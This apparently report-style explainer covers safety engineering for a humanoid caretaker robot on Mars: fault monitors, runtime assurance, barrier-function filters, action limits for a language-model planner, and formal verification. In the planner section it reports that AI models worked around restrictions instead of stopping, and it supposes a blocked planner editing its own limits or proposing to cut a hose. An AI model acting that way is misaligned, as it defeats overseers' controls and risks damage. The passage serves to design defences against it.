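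Trouble with the camera navigation had already triggered an emergency landing on the previous flight, Flight 71. Ingenuity hit the sand moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for. The helicopter had detected the fault and responded, but to land safely it needed the speed measurement it had just lost. The team planned Flight 72 partly to work out where Ingenuity was, and the helicopter had to take off from the same kind of ground.

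Ingenuity's designers expected five flights over flat, pebbly terrain. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), which presents a navigation method for a later Mars helicopter, notes that Ingenuity's navigation system relied on the ground being flat. The system worked far longer than planned, but dozens of successful flights over pebbles were weak evidence that it would work over smooth, steep ripples.

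Ingenuity had survived a different camera fault on its sixth flight, in May 2021. About 54 seconds after take-off, the system lost one picture, and every later picture carried the wrong time. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, so the helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* credits a control system with a wide margin for timing errors and a decision to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. Neither safeguard required the helicopter to diagnose the fault, so both could protect it from a problem nobody had predicted.

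A caretaker could lose track of its position beside blank wall panels or on smooth dust. It should stop walking as soon as it sees too few features, while its last position estimate is still good. Unlike a helicopter in flight, it could then stand or sit without a camera, using the sensors in its feet and pelvis.

### Finding the cause, including causes nobody foresaw

A monitor can start a recovery by itself when the right response is simple. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier installed R2U2 on a small student-built satellite and gave it 22 rules about the power system. One rule required most of the equipment to stay off for 30 minutes after the satellite left the space station. When the satellite broke a rule, its computer carried out a response that engineers had chosen beforehand, such as resetting a data line.

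In mock launches on the ground, the team deliberately switched equipment on and off. The satellite recovered from eight kinds of power fault, and the monitor exposed a possible error in the power supplier's software. The satellite ran its checks every five seconds, which would be often enough to catch slow battery problems in a caretaker robot but not to keep it balanced.

Choosing a response is harder when several parts are faulty at once. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying the faults that explain why a particular rule was broken. In one example, a generator is running but the power line it should feed is dead. A second generator is switched off, and its circuit breaker has stuck open. Conventional diagnosis lists both generators' breakers as faulty, but the new method identifies only the first generator's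 breaker as the cause, because the other made no difference while its generator was off.

The method makes this distinction by checking whether the rule would still have been broken without a given fault. If so, it drops that fault from the explanation. On models of generator systems, between 76% and 80% of the conventional diagnoses included at least one irrelevant fault. Removing such faults could prevent a caretaker robot from making an unnecessary repair. For example, if coolant stops flowing, the robot should not open the loop to replace a broken sensor unrelated to the blockage.

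The method is also fast because it does most of its computation beforehand. In the tests, preparation took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took between 0.0001 and 0.04 seconds, which is quick enough even for many balance problems. However, Bozzano and colleagues tested it only on models of electrical systems, and it examines the system at a single moment. They left timed behaviour, temporary faults and common-cause failures for later work. Two of these arose on Robonaut 2, whose knee rule compared readings before and after a jump (timed behaviour) and whose missing return wire stopped all three processors (a common-cause failure).

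A diagnosis also depends on people describing the system and its rules correctly. NASA chose R2U2 to monitor software for the now-cancelled Gateway station. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier explain how they prepared the monitor for that role in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, and call writing specifications the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. They let engineers use readable names in the rules instead of labels such as "a0". To check that the monitor follows its rules, they compared its answers with those of a slower, simpler program on more than 2,000 combinations of rules and inputs. Such tests cannot show whether the rules themselves are right.

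The published rules for detecting sensor faults in Robonaut 2's knee appear to contain an error. As printed, the rule for the leg-side sensor checks whether the motor-side sensor has moved. If both sensors started in the same section, the monitor would flag both as faulty when the motor-side sensor jumped, and neither when the leg-side sensor jumped. The error is probably a misprint, since the replay test succeeded, but a monitor would apply a mistaken rule exactly as written.

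Even well-written rules cover only the faults that somebody thought of. No rule about knee angles would have caught Robonaut 2's missing wire. Engineers can add broader checks that detect bad effects without identifying their cause. For example, the robot could compare the energy it uses to raise an arm with the energy the same movement took a month earlier. A rise might come from a worn gear, dust in a joint or a dragging cable. The comparison would not show which, but the robot could still put down its load, sit and ask for help.

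Engineers can also train a program on normal operation so that it flags unusual readings. This doesn't require a list of faults, but unusual readings are not always dangerous. The first emergency repair at a base would look unusual even if the robot did everything correctly, and stopping the robot could do more harm than letting it continue. It is safer for these alarms to make the robot slow down or call Earth than to cut its power.

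When the robot stops for an unknown reason, people on Earth need detailed data to find out why. Grip said the Ingenuity investigators had no "black boxes or eyewitnesses", and the investigation recommended more robust handling of data when something goes wrong. A caretaker could keep a full recording of the minute before each stop. If it had 350 sensors, each producing two bytes 100 times a second, the recording would take 4.2 megabytes. Sending it through a Mars orbiter at 2 megabits per second would take about 17 seconds.

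Engineers could then write a new rule, test it on a matching robot on Earth and send it to the caretaker. R2U2 accepts new rules without changes to its circuits, so an update need not disturb the joint controller on the same chip. The new rule would protect the robot only if the fault recurred. The first time, the caretaker would have to rely on its general checks and its ability to reach a safe state without knowing the cause.

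## Putting enforceable limits on learned control

A caretaker robot whose sensors and motors all work can still break a coolant line if its control program sends the wrong command. Engineers cannot find and correct a faulty rule inside a learned policy, so they apply external limits to every command it sends.

### What robots learn and how it goes wrong

Engineers usually train walking policies with reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries movements, and a program scores each attempt, adding points for moving at the requested speed and subtracting them for falling. Over millions of attempts, the training adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. Engineers vary the simulated friction, masses and motor strength so that the policy will also work on a real robot, which never quite matches the simulation.

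Robots often learn to handle objects from demonstrations. People steer the robot through a task such as connecting a hose, perhaps hundreds of times, and the policy learns to reproduce their movements from the camera images. Models such as Gemini Robotics 2.5 extend this to many tasks by turning images and a written instruction into movements. A language-model planner works at a higher level, turning a goal such as "replace pump 2" into a list of steps for other programs to carry out.

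Learned controllers are all vulnerable to distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, to do a front flip. It succeeded every time under the random variations used in training, in 86% of attempts when the researchers doubled those variations, and in 15% when they doubled them again. Training ended each attempt as soon as the robot strayed from the planned motion, so the robot never practised recovering. Policies learned from demonstrations can have the same weakness, because skilled operators seldom show how to rescue a bad grasp.

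A badly specified goal can produce a policy that scores well and does the wrong thing. Ju and colleagues also tried to train a single policy to complete the flip while avoiding damage. When they trained it from scratch, it either cut the flip short without turning upside down or did not flip at all. A caretaker that lost points for touching pipes might learn to stay away from the valve it was supposed to close. If it gained too many points for speed, it might pull on a hose before the coupling had released.

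The robot may also act on wrong information about the scene. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a G1 had to press a button with its finger. The researchers turned the panel by 5 degrees but left the robot with the old map. The robot went through every phase of the job without pressing the button. A caretaker that made this mistake with a valve could report the valve closed and move on to uncoupling the hose.

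More varied training makes all these errors rarer, and engineers can prove some properties of a neural network before launch, but the robot still needs protection from the remaining bad commands.

### Handing control to a trusted backup

Runtime assurance enforces limits on an untrusted learned controller in three steps. First, the controller proposes a command. A checker then predicts where the robot would be after carrying it out for one short interval, and whether a backup controller could still bring the robot to a safe state from there. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.

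Suppose a hand is moving towards a coolant pipe at 0.20 metres per second, and the backup needs 3 centimetres to stop it. The checker runs 50 times a second, so the hand moves 0.4 centimetres between checks. At 6 centimetres from the pipe, another interval would leave 5.6 centimetres, so the checker allows the command. At 3.2 centimetres, another interval would leave only 2.8, so the backup starts braking. A monitor that responded only when the hand touched the pipe would be too late to prevent the collision, even if it detected every contact.

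This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *S3A* (2012) sums up its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers, avionics and remote-controlled cars. In aircraft, the backup can be very simple. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

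The backup has to be a different program from the learned policy it replaces, because a copy of that policy would share its mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in general.

Simplex's safety guarantee also holds only if the checker and the backup both run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses. That can be difficult even in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues aimed to complete each cycle on a real G1 within 20 milliseconds, but 461 cycles overran, and one took 36.8 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.20 metres per second would travel about 0.7 centimetres during that cycle instead of the intended 0.4. The checker should therefore assume the longest possible interval, and a caretaker should run it on the hardened processor.

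Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. This is hard for a humanoid, whose best balance controllers may themselves be learned. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. A robot could, for example, store the last recovery plan that passed the check and carry it out if the next plan fails. The checker needs an accurate model of how the robot will move, and someone still has to verify that model.

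### A speed limit that tightens near an obstacle

A backup that takes over completely interrupts the job. A safety filter can be less disruptive because it changes the command only as much as necessary. Engineers often build one from a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For a hand near a panel, *h* can be the distance between them. The filter enforces the condition

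d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the distance changes, and *α* is a constant that the engineers choose. The distance may shrink, but no faster than a rate proportional to the distance left. If the proposed command meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the closest command that meets it.

Suppose *α* is 2 per second and the hand moves straight towards the panel. Its speed may then be at most twice the remaining distance per second, which is 0.20 metres per second at 10 centimetres, 0.10 at 5 centimetres and 0.02 at 1 centimetre. A hand that started 10 centimetres away and always moved at the limit would be 1.4 centimetres away after one second and 0.2 centimetres away after two.

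If the robot's distance measurement can be off by 3 centimetres, a panel measured at 10 centimetres may be only 7 centimetres away, so the speed limit drops to 0.14 metres per second. The hand also has to stop when the measured distance reaches 3 centimetres, even though the panel may still be 6 centimetres away. More accurate sensors therefore let the robot move faster and work closer to the panel.

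The filter has to permit intended contact, such as the hand pressing a button on the panel, and prevent all other contact. Liu and colleagues compared ways of doing this in simulation, running each one nine times. In some runs they twisted the hand or added sideways movement to imitate a poor command.

| Limits on the hand | Runs that pressed the button safely |
|---|---|
| No filter | 5 of 9 |
| Any part of the hand may touch the button and its guard | 6 of 9 |
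| Only the index fingertip may touch the button | 6 of 9 |
| Only the fingertip may touch, and it must stay centred and withdraw straight | 9 of 9 |

When any part of the hand was allowed to touch the target, the middle finger pressed on the guard with 8 to 9 newtons. Restricting contact to the fingertip protected the guard, but without the rules on direction, the robot never pressed the button in three runs. Those rules kept the fingertip lined up with the button, so the robot could press it while meeting all the limits.

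### Why a walking robot is harder to protect

The hand's speed limit assumes that the arm can keep within it and that the rest of the body stays in place, but both assumptions often fail for a walking robot.

A humanoid robot's possible movements change whenever a foot lands or lifts. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) commanded a simulated G1 to lean so far that it would topple. A filter that ignored foot contact with the floor kept the body within its balance limit only by lifting the feet off the ground. When the researchers held the feet down without correcting the filter's equations, the robot exceeded the limit. The filter therefore needs the right equations for each combination of feet on the ground, and a foot that slips or lands early can make those equations wrong mid-step.

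Motor limits also restrict how large *α* can be. With *α* at 2 per second, a hand 10 centimetres from a panel never has to brake harder than 0.4 metres per second squared, which is easy for a robot arm. With *α* at 20, the rule allows 2 metres per second at the same distance and then requires braking at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity on Earth. If the motors reach their maximum force before they can brake that hard, the hand can hit the panel even though every command obeyed the rule.

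A learned policy between the filter and the motors adds another source of error. Morton and colleagues filtered a "karate chop" so that the requested motion stopped above a table, but the policy overshot. A second filter on the policy's motor commands prevented this. Such a filter must also protect the robot's balance, because a sudden change in the force at one joint can make the robot fall.

Stopping the whole body may take one or more further steps. In a common simplified model of walking, a robot comes to rest if it puts its foot a distance *v*√(*z*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed, *z* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the strength of gravity. For a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second with its centre of mass 1 metre up, this distance is 16 centimetres on Earth, 26 on Mars and 39 on the Moon. A backup tuned on Earth would step too short on the Moon, and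 the robot would tip forward over its foot. Even a correctly tuned backup could fail if a pipe lay where the foot had to land.

The checker therefore has to predict whether the robot could stop from its present position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this. They recorded a real G1 as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. Then they loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator, triggered an emergency stop at each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. Picking up and putting down were the riskiest phases, because an arm could strike something nearby as the robot returned to its standing pose.

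In five new runs of the real robot, the monitor flagged 94.1% of the moments from which a simulated stop would fail, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of those from which a stop would succeed. The monitor did not yet trigger stops itself. If it had, the false alarms would have kept interrupting the work. In a separate simulation with a floor that gripped more than in training, it flagged only 75% of the dangerous moments, down from 89%. The robot tended to tip over its feet when it stopped abruptly, which the monitor had not learned to predict.

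Sun and colleagues go too far in arguing that a stricter setting, which caught over 99% of dangerous moments, would satisfy Safety Integrity Level 2, an industrial standard of reliability. The 99% figure comes from simulation, and at that setting the monitor recognised only 62% of the safe moments. Also, an integrity level applies to the whole stopping system, including the sensors, computers and backup controller.

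A backup may fail along with the main controller if both rely on the same sensors. If dust makes a pipe look farther away than it is, the policy moves the robot too close and the checker allows it. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex idea to perception, pairing a learned system with a safety system that is easier to check. A caretaker's backup could avoid the problem when the robot only needs to stand still, which doesn't require cameras.

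Noisy sensor data can also make filters unreliable. *CBF-RL* (2025) therefore applies a barrier filter during training, so that the policy learns to avoid unsafe movements even with noisy data. This should reduce how often a filter has to act on the real robot. If engineers then removed the filter, however, safe behaviour would depend entirely on the learned policy.

### Tests of safety filters on real humanoids

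Filters have worked best on real humanoids when the robot stood still and only its arms moved. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on TOCABI, a human-sized, 102-kilogram robot. An operator steered its hand towards a box, and the filter had to keep the two apart. The filter added a margin to account for differences between commanded and actual movement.

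The filter kept the hand clear of the limit in all four approaches with a larger margin, but when only the margin was reduced, the hand crossed the limit in all three approaches, by up to 8 centimetres. The limit was set some distance outside the box, so the hand would not have gone that far into the box itself. A margin tuned on Earth may not suit a robot whose joints have worn or stiffened in the cold.

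Liu and colleagues tested their filter on a real G1 beside two unpowered electrical safety switches. In each of 12 rounds, an operator used a tool on the robot's wrist to work one switch, then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other. The filter was meant to keep the tool at least 5 centimetres from the wrong switch. The robot never touched that switch, and the arm crossed the 5-centimetre boundary by less than a millimetre.

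The robot operated the right switch in 10 of the 12 rounds. In the other two, the operator had changed the target and the tool could not reach the new one from where the robot stood. There were no comparison rounds without the filter, so the filter's effect on task success is unclear. The filter changed 8% of commands when the robot stood in one place and 27% when it stood in another, closer to the wall.

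In one round, the arm froze for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch on the robot's map, and the software could no longer calculate a valid limit. It held the arm still, so the calculation kept failing until the operator ordered the arm back to its starting position. On Mars, a robot holding an open hose might not be able to wait for that order. A filter needs its own way out of this state, such as retracing the last few centimetres of the movement.

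Filters have had more trouble with walking. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that a G1 with a plain barrier filter either hit an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach its goal, depending on how cautious the settings were. The filter assumed that the robot would walk exactly as commanded. The researchers recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a network to predict how the robot's movement would differ from its commands. With that correction, the robot avoided the obstacle. The researchers did not report how many trials they ran.

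In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained safety filters, which are networks that estimate from sensor data whether a walking G1 robot can still avoid an obstacle and steer it away if necessary. Li tested them in the laboratory on ten layouts with a bin in the robot's path, then trained them further on 157 recordings of a real robot and repeated the test.

| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the real robot | After further training |
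|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter degraded most when moved to the real world. A learned safety filter can fail through distribution shift, just like the policy it protects. With both sensors and further training, the robot reached its goal in eight of ten layouts. It would have hit the bin every time without a filter, so here the filter improved task success. But one collision in ten is far too many for a robot that walks among coolant lines. The further training would also be hard to repeat at an empty base, because people collected the recordings by steering the robot around real obstacles.

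Ju and colleagues tested a system for a robot that is already losing control during a flip. The system can continue the flip, abandon it and land on the feet, or fall in a way that protects the head and hands. Two networks estimate whether the robot would stay upright for the next second or so under each of the first two options. The system continues the flip if that looks safe, tries to land if only landing looks safe, and otherwise takes the protective fall.

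In simulation with strong disturbances, this cut the share of attempts in which the head hit the ground from 27.7% to 1.6%. The share of completed flips fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 59.6%. The team then tried side flips on a real humanoid, the LimX Oli. In 15 of 18 trials, the option that the system finally chose achieved its aim. The team had made the system more cautious in order to test the backups, and all but two trials used one, so the 15 successes should not be read as 15 successful flips.

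A caretaker has no reason to do flips, but if it trips over a hose, it must also choose between recovering and falling safely. The backups in this system are learned and sometimes fail. When the researchers triggered them by hand, the robot landed on its feet in 17 of 19 trials and protected its head and hands in 12 of 16. A caretaker must also protect the habitat when it falls, so it might have to land on its expensive hands to avoid hitting a pipe. *SafeFall* (2025), a similar system tested on a G1, is designed to limit damage to the robot and does not cope well with falls on stairs or ledges.

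### Limits on a planner that uses language

A force limit or safety filter cannot detect whether the robot is opening the wrong valve, because the movement may be gentle and well controlled. A language-model planner therefore needs limits on the actions it can request as well as on the resulting movements.

Engineers can start with a list of permitted actions, such as "close valve", "uncouple hose" and "call Earth". The planner chooses from the list, and separate software rejects anything else. Each action has to be specific, because an entry such as "move the hand to any position" or "run this program" would let the planner do almost anything the list was meant to prevent.

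Actions that are safe alone may be dangerous in the wrong order, so each one also needs preconditions. Rollin' Justin's software already stores what must be true before each action. For a caretaker, the checker should confirm these conditions from sensors, since the planner's own account of the scene may be wrong. Some limits should apply even after the checker has approved an action. For a pump replacement, they might look like this:

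| Requested action | What the checker confirms first | Limit that the planner cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Close a valve | The valve's barcode matches the approved job | Maximum twisting force at the wrist |
| Uncouple a hose | Both valves read shut, the flow meter reads zero and Earth has approved | Maximum pull on the hose |
| Lift out the pump | Its power is off and both hoses are capped | Maximum speed while carrying a load |
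| Reopen the valves | The new hoses are locked in place and have passed a pressure test | Valves close automatically if the pressure drops |

Liu and colleagues cite an electricity company that requires staff to check a switch's nameplate and location, confirm the sequence, operate the switch and verify that it has moved. Their simulated robot had to pass comparable checks before pressing its button. The request to press stayed pending until the fingertip was within 2 millimetres of the button and close to its centre.

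The planner should not be able to edit the action list, the preconditions or the force limits. These belong on a separate processor that accepts changes only from Earth. Otherwise, a planner blocked by one of these restrictions could change it. Evidence from software agents, though not from robots, suggests this is a realistic concern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which its models mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

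A rejected request should therefore count as a warning. If the checker stops the robot from uncoupling a hose because a valve reads open, the planner might propose cutting the hose or loosening the pump's bolts instead. The action list would block cutting the hose, but it might allow loosening the bolts if another job includes that step. After two rejections in the same job, for example, the robot could put down its tools, move to a safe state and send the whole sequence of requests to Earth.

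Strict lists of permitted actions make the robot less useful for unexpected repairs, the work for which a humanoid is most attractive. If a bracket has bent across the pump, for example, there may be no permitted action for bending it back. People on Earth could write a new action, test it on a matching robot and send it with its own preconditions and force limit, but that might take days. For repairs that cannot wait that long, mission planners would have to decide beforehand whether to give the robot broader permissions or let it shut down the cooling loop.

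## Proving properties of the control software before launch

A formal proof can show before launch that a program will never send a particular bad command, as long as the stated assumptions hold. A runtime check, by contrast, stops the command just before the robot carries it out. Unlike tests, which cover only the situations somebody tried, a proof covers every situation allowed by a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings.

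Different parts of the software need different proof methods. Written mission rules involve a limited number of situations, so a computer can check them all. A neural network has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a tool has to check whole ranges of them at once. To prove anything about the robot's movements, engineers also need equations for its body and whatever it touches.

### Checking every path through the mission rules

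Model checking is an automatic search through every situation a program can reach. Suppose a caretaker robot must never release a pump unless a shelf is supporting it. A small model can use three yes-or-no facts, which make eight combinations: whether the pump is on the shelf, whether the program has recorded confirmation of support, and whether the hand is open. The program can lower the pump, lift it, confirm support (only if the pump is on the shelf) and release the pump (only if the confirmation is on record).

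A model checker would find that this program can drop the pump in four steps. The robot lowers the pump, confirms that it is supported, lifts it again because a fault has interrupted the job, and then releases it because the old confirmation is still on record. Engineers can fix this by making the program erase the confirmation whenever the robot lifts the pump. The program can then reach only four of the eight combinations, none of which has the hand open while the pump is in the air. Ordinary tests could easily miss the original error because it appears only if the interruption comes between the confirmation and the release.

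A robot that never opened its hand would obey the rule against releasing the pump before support is confirmed. Engineers therefore need a second rule requiring the robot to eventually release the pump if support is confirmed and stays confirmed. Unlike a runtime monitor, a model checker can test this rule without a time limit, by looking for a loop in which support stays confirmed but the robot never releases the pump.

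Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 30 facts give about a billion. Verification tools can often handle that many by grouping similar combinations. They could not do the same for the robot's whole body, because even if each of Valkyrie's 44 joints had only ten possible positions, there would be 10^44 combinations.

### Verified software for a simulated Mars rover

Researchers have applied these methods to space-rover software, though mostly in simulation. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover a program that chose where to drive. The rover patrolled three waypoints, but had to skip any with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

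No single tool suited all of the software, so the team used four.

| Part of the software | Method | Example of what the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision program | Model checking of the program itself | After choosing to drive to a waypoint, the rover eventually records that it is there |
| Response to sensor readings | Proof about a simplified version of the program | The rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready |
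| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | Model checking of a description of the messages | Every command eventually gets a result |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | Runtime monitors | Wind and radiation readings are never negative |

The first property concerns the rover's recorded position. If the wheels slipped and the navigation software did not detect the slip, the rover could record that it had arrived while it was several metres away, and the property would still hold.

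Cardoso and colleagues also assumed in their model that the rover had a correct map and enough battery power. They considered it infeasible to prove the rover's C++ and Python code correct, so they checked models of the code and monitored the real messages. A mistake in translating the code into a model could therefore have hidden a fault.

The four results also need to fit together. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) proposes writing down what each program assumes and what it guarantees. In the pump example, the release program assumes that a recorded confirmation means the shelf is carrying the pump, so the program that reads the force sensor has to guarantee this. If it guarantees only that the force on the wrist has fallen, the release program's assumption remains unproven, because the force would also fall if the pump were hanging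 from a hose.

Model checking can also show that a robot lacks the information to do its job. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) examined a Curiosity mission in which the rover could not observe everything that mattered. In one case, no strategy could guarantee success, even if the rover remembered everything it had observed. If a caretaker's mission failed such a check, designers could add a sensor before launch.

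### Enclosing every output of a neural network

A neural network has no readable rules to check, but its arithmetic is simple. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. In the most common design, the unit then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Bound propagation applies this arithmetic to a range of inputs instead of a single input. Suppose a unit calculates 2*x* − *y*, and *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 1. The total is lowest when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, and highest when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so it lies between −1 and 2. After the unit replaces negative totals with zero, its output lies between 0 and 2. The tool repeats this for every unit until it has a range for the network's final output. If that output is a wrist force and the top of the range is below the force limit, the network cannot exceed the limit for any of those inputs.

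The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two identical units each pass on the same input *x*, and the network subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0. But if *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, a tool that bounds each unit separately gives both of them the range 0 to 1. Because it doesn't track that both units received the same *x*, it has to allow for one being 0 while the other is 1, so it gives the difference as −1 to 1.

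Splitting the inputs into smaller cases narrows the calculated range. If *x* lies between 0 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 1, the calculated difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten pieces, the range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. However, cutting each of six inputs into ten pieces gives a million cases, and 12 inputs give a trillion.

Better tools keep a formula for each unit in terms of the original inputs, so they can work out that *x* − *x* is 0. They still lose accuracy at units whose total might be positive or negative. A tool can consider two cases for each of these units, one in which the unit passes on its total and one in which it outputs zero. Twenty such units make about a million cases, but the tool can skip many of them because it stops splitting a case once its bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

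### What the best tools can prove

Developers compare these tools at a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the stated property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on four groups of problems. The parameters are mostly the network's weights.

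| Network's job | Inputs | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | About 150,000 | 138 million | Proved in all 18 problems that stated changes to the pixels would not change the answer |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 5 | 13,000 | Proved 139 properties and disproved 47 |
| Showing that a simulated drone's controller is stable | 6 | 275 | Proved 68 properties and disproved 12 |
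| Showing that simple controlled systems stay safe | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | Proved 6 properties and disproved 6 |

A small network can be harder to verify than a larger one. Each proof about the photograph network covers only limited changes to one picture. If a caretaker used such a network to recognise valves, a proof about one photograph of a valve would not cover a photograph of the same valve taken from the other side of the room. The drone network is tiny, but its proofs have to cover whole regions of possible positions and speeds. Two of the 13 tools settled all 80 drone problems, and none of the others settled more than nine.

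The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A caretaker's engineers should want this kind of check for any proof that the habitat's safety depends on.

### From one output to the robot's movement

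A command that is safe when issued can lead to an accident a second later. To rule that out, engineers calculate the reachable set, which contains every position and speed the robot could have after a given time.

Suppose a hand starts between 0 and 2 centimetres along a track and moves at 9 to 11 centimetres per second towards a pipe at 30 centimetres. After one second it is between 9 and 13 centimetres along, and after two seconds between 18 and 24, so it cannot have touched the pipe. After three seconds the range is 27 to 35 centimetres, which includes the pipe, so the proof fails unless the controller slows the hand. The range widens with time, and loose bounds on a neural controller's output would widen it faster.

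Engineers can also work backwards from a possible accident. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that a backward calculation identifies the states from which safety is guaranteed, while a forward calculation suits a known set of starting states.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) calculated reachable sets for much larger systems, including a simulated group of six linked drones with 72 state variables (the numbers needed to describe the group's condition at one moment). Their bounds on the drones' positions over two seconds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges from 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling can miss extreme cases, so the true ranges lie between the two.

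A simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables gave looser results. After one second, the calculated horizontal range of its hand was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled one. Splitting the starting conditions into 512 cases cut this to 1.53 times but took about seven times as long. Longer periods were even harder to analyze. In tests of a neural controller on a single drone over periods up to five times as long as in the main experiments, the calculated range became infinite in 42% of cases. Splitting reduced this to 24%.

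### Certificates of stability and safety

A certificate can prove a property for all future time without following the robot step by step. A Lyapunov function, the usual certificate of stability, assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. For a robot balancing upright, the simplest candidate is the square of its tilt. If every control step reduces the tilt by 10% to 30%, the square falls to at most 81% of its previous value. Engineers have to prove this for only one step from every tilt in the region, and it then follows for all later steps. After 20 steps, the tilt is at most about 12% of its initial value.

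A real robot's tilt may grow for a moment while the robot is still swinging, so the certificate has to combine tilt with speed. Researchers increasingly train a second neural network to find a suitable combination. A barrier certificate shows only that the robot will never cross a limit, such as a tilt of 10 degrees, not that it will come to rest. The safety filters that correct a robot's commands during operation rely on the same idea.

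In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers and certificates together for a path-tracking system and an inverted pendulum, which has its weight above its pivot. They built some of the certificate networks so that the value was always positive away from the target, and for these they only had to prove that the value decreased as the system moved. They divided the region of possible states into boxes and calculated an upper bound on the change in value in each box. If every bound was below zero, the certificate held throughout the region.

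The proof had to leave out a small zone around the target, where the decrease is too slight to verify reliably. Such a proof can show that a pendulum returns close to upright, which would usually be enough for a caretaker robot, but not that it settles exactly there.

Other recent proofs also concern small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, a system with three state variables. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) studies a two-wheeled balancing robot, which is closer to a humanoid. The robot's motors are too weak for any controller to recover from every starting position, so the certificate can cover only a limited region. A certificate for a humanoid would also be limited, because a hard enough push will always knock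 the robot over.

### Adding a camera

Most of these controllers receive exact numbers for position and speed, but a caretaker has to work from camera images. To verify a controller that uses images, engineers need a model that gives every image the camera might produce from each position. They usually train a second network to generate these images.

Images also make the bounds looser. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that a wide range of positions produces a wide range of values for each pixel, which the controller then turns into a wide range of actions. This resembles the problem with the two identical units, because all the pixels change together when the camera moves, but separate ranges for each pixel allow combinations that no real scene could produce.

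*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verified a simulated car that had to brake for a stationary obstacle. The system had two state variables, distance and speed. One network estimated the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image, and another, with layers of 400 and 300 units, chose how hard to brake.

The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. Some of those failures were unavoidable, because the car needs about 57 metres to stop from its top starting speed of 30 metres per second, even with full braking. The work took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and the last fifth of the cells took about 880 of those hours.

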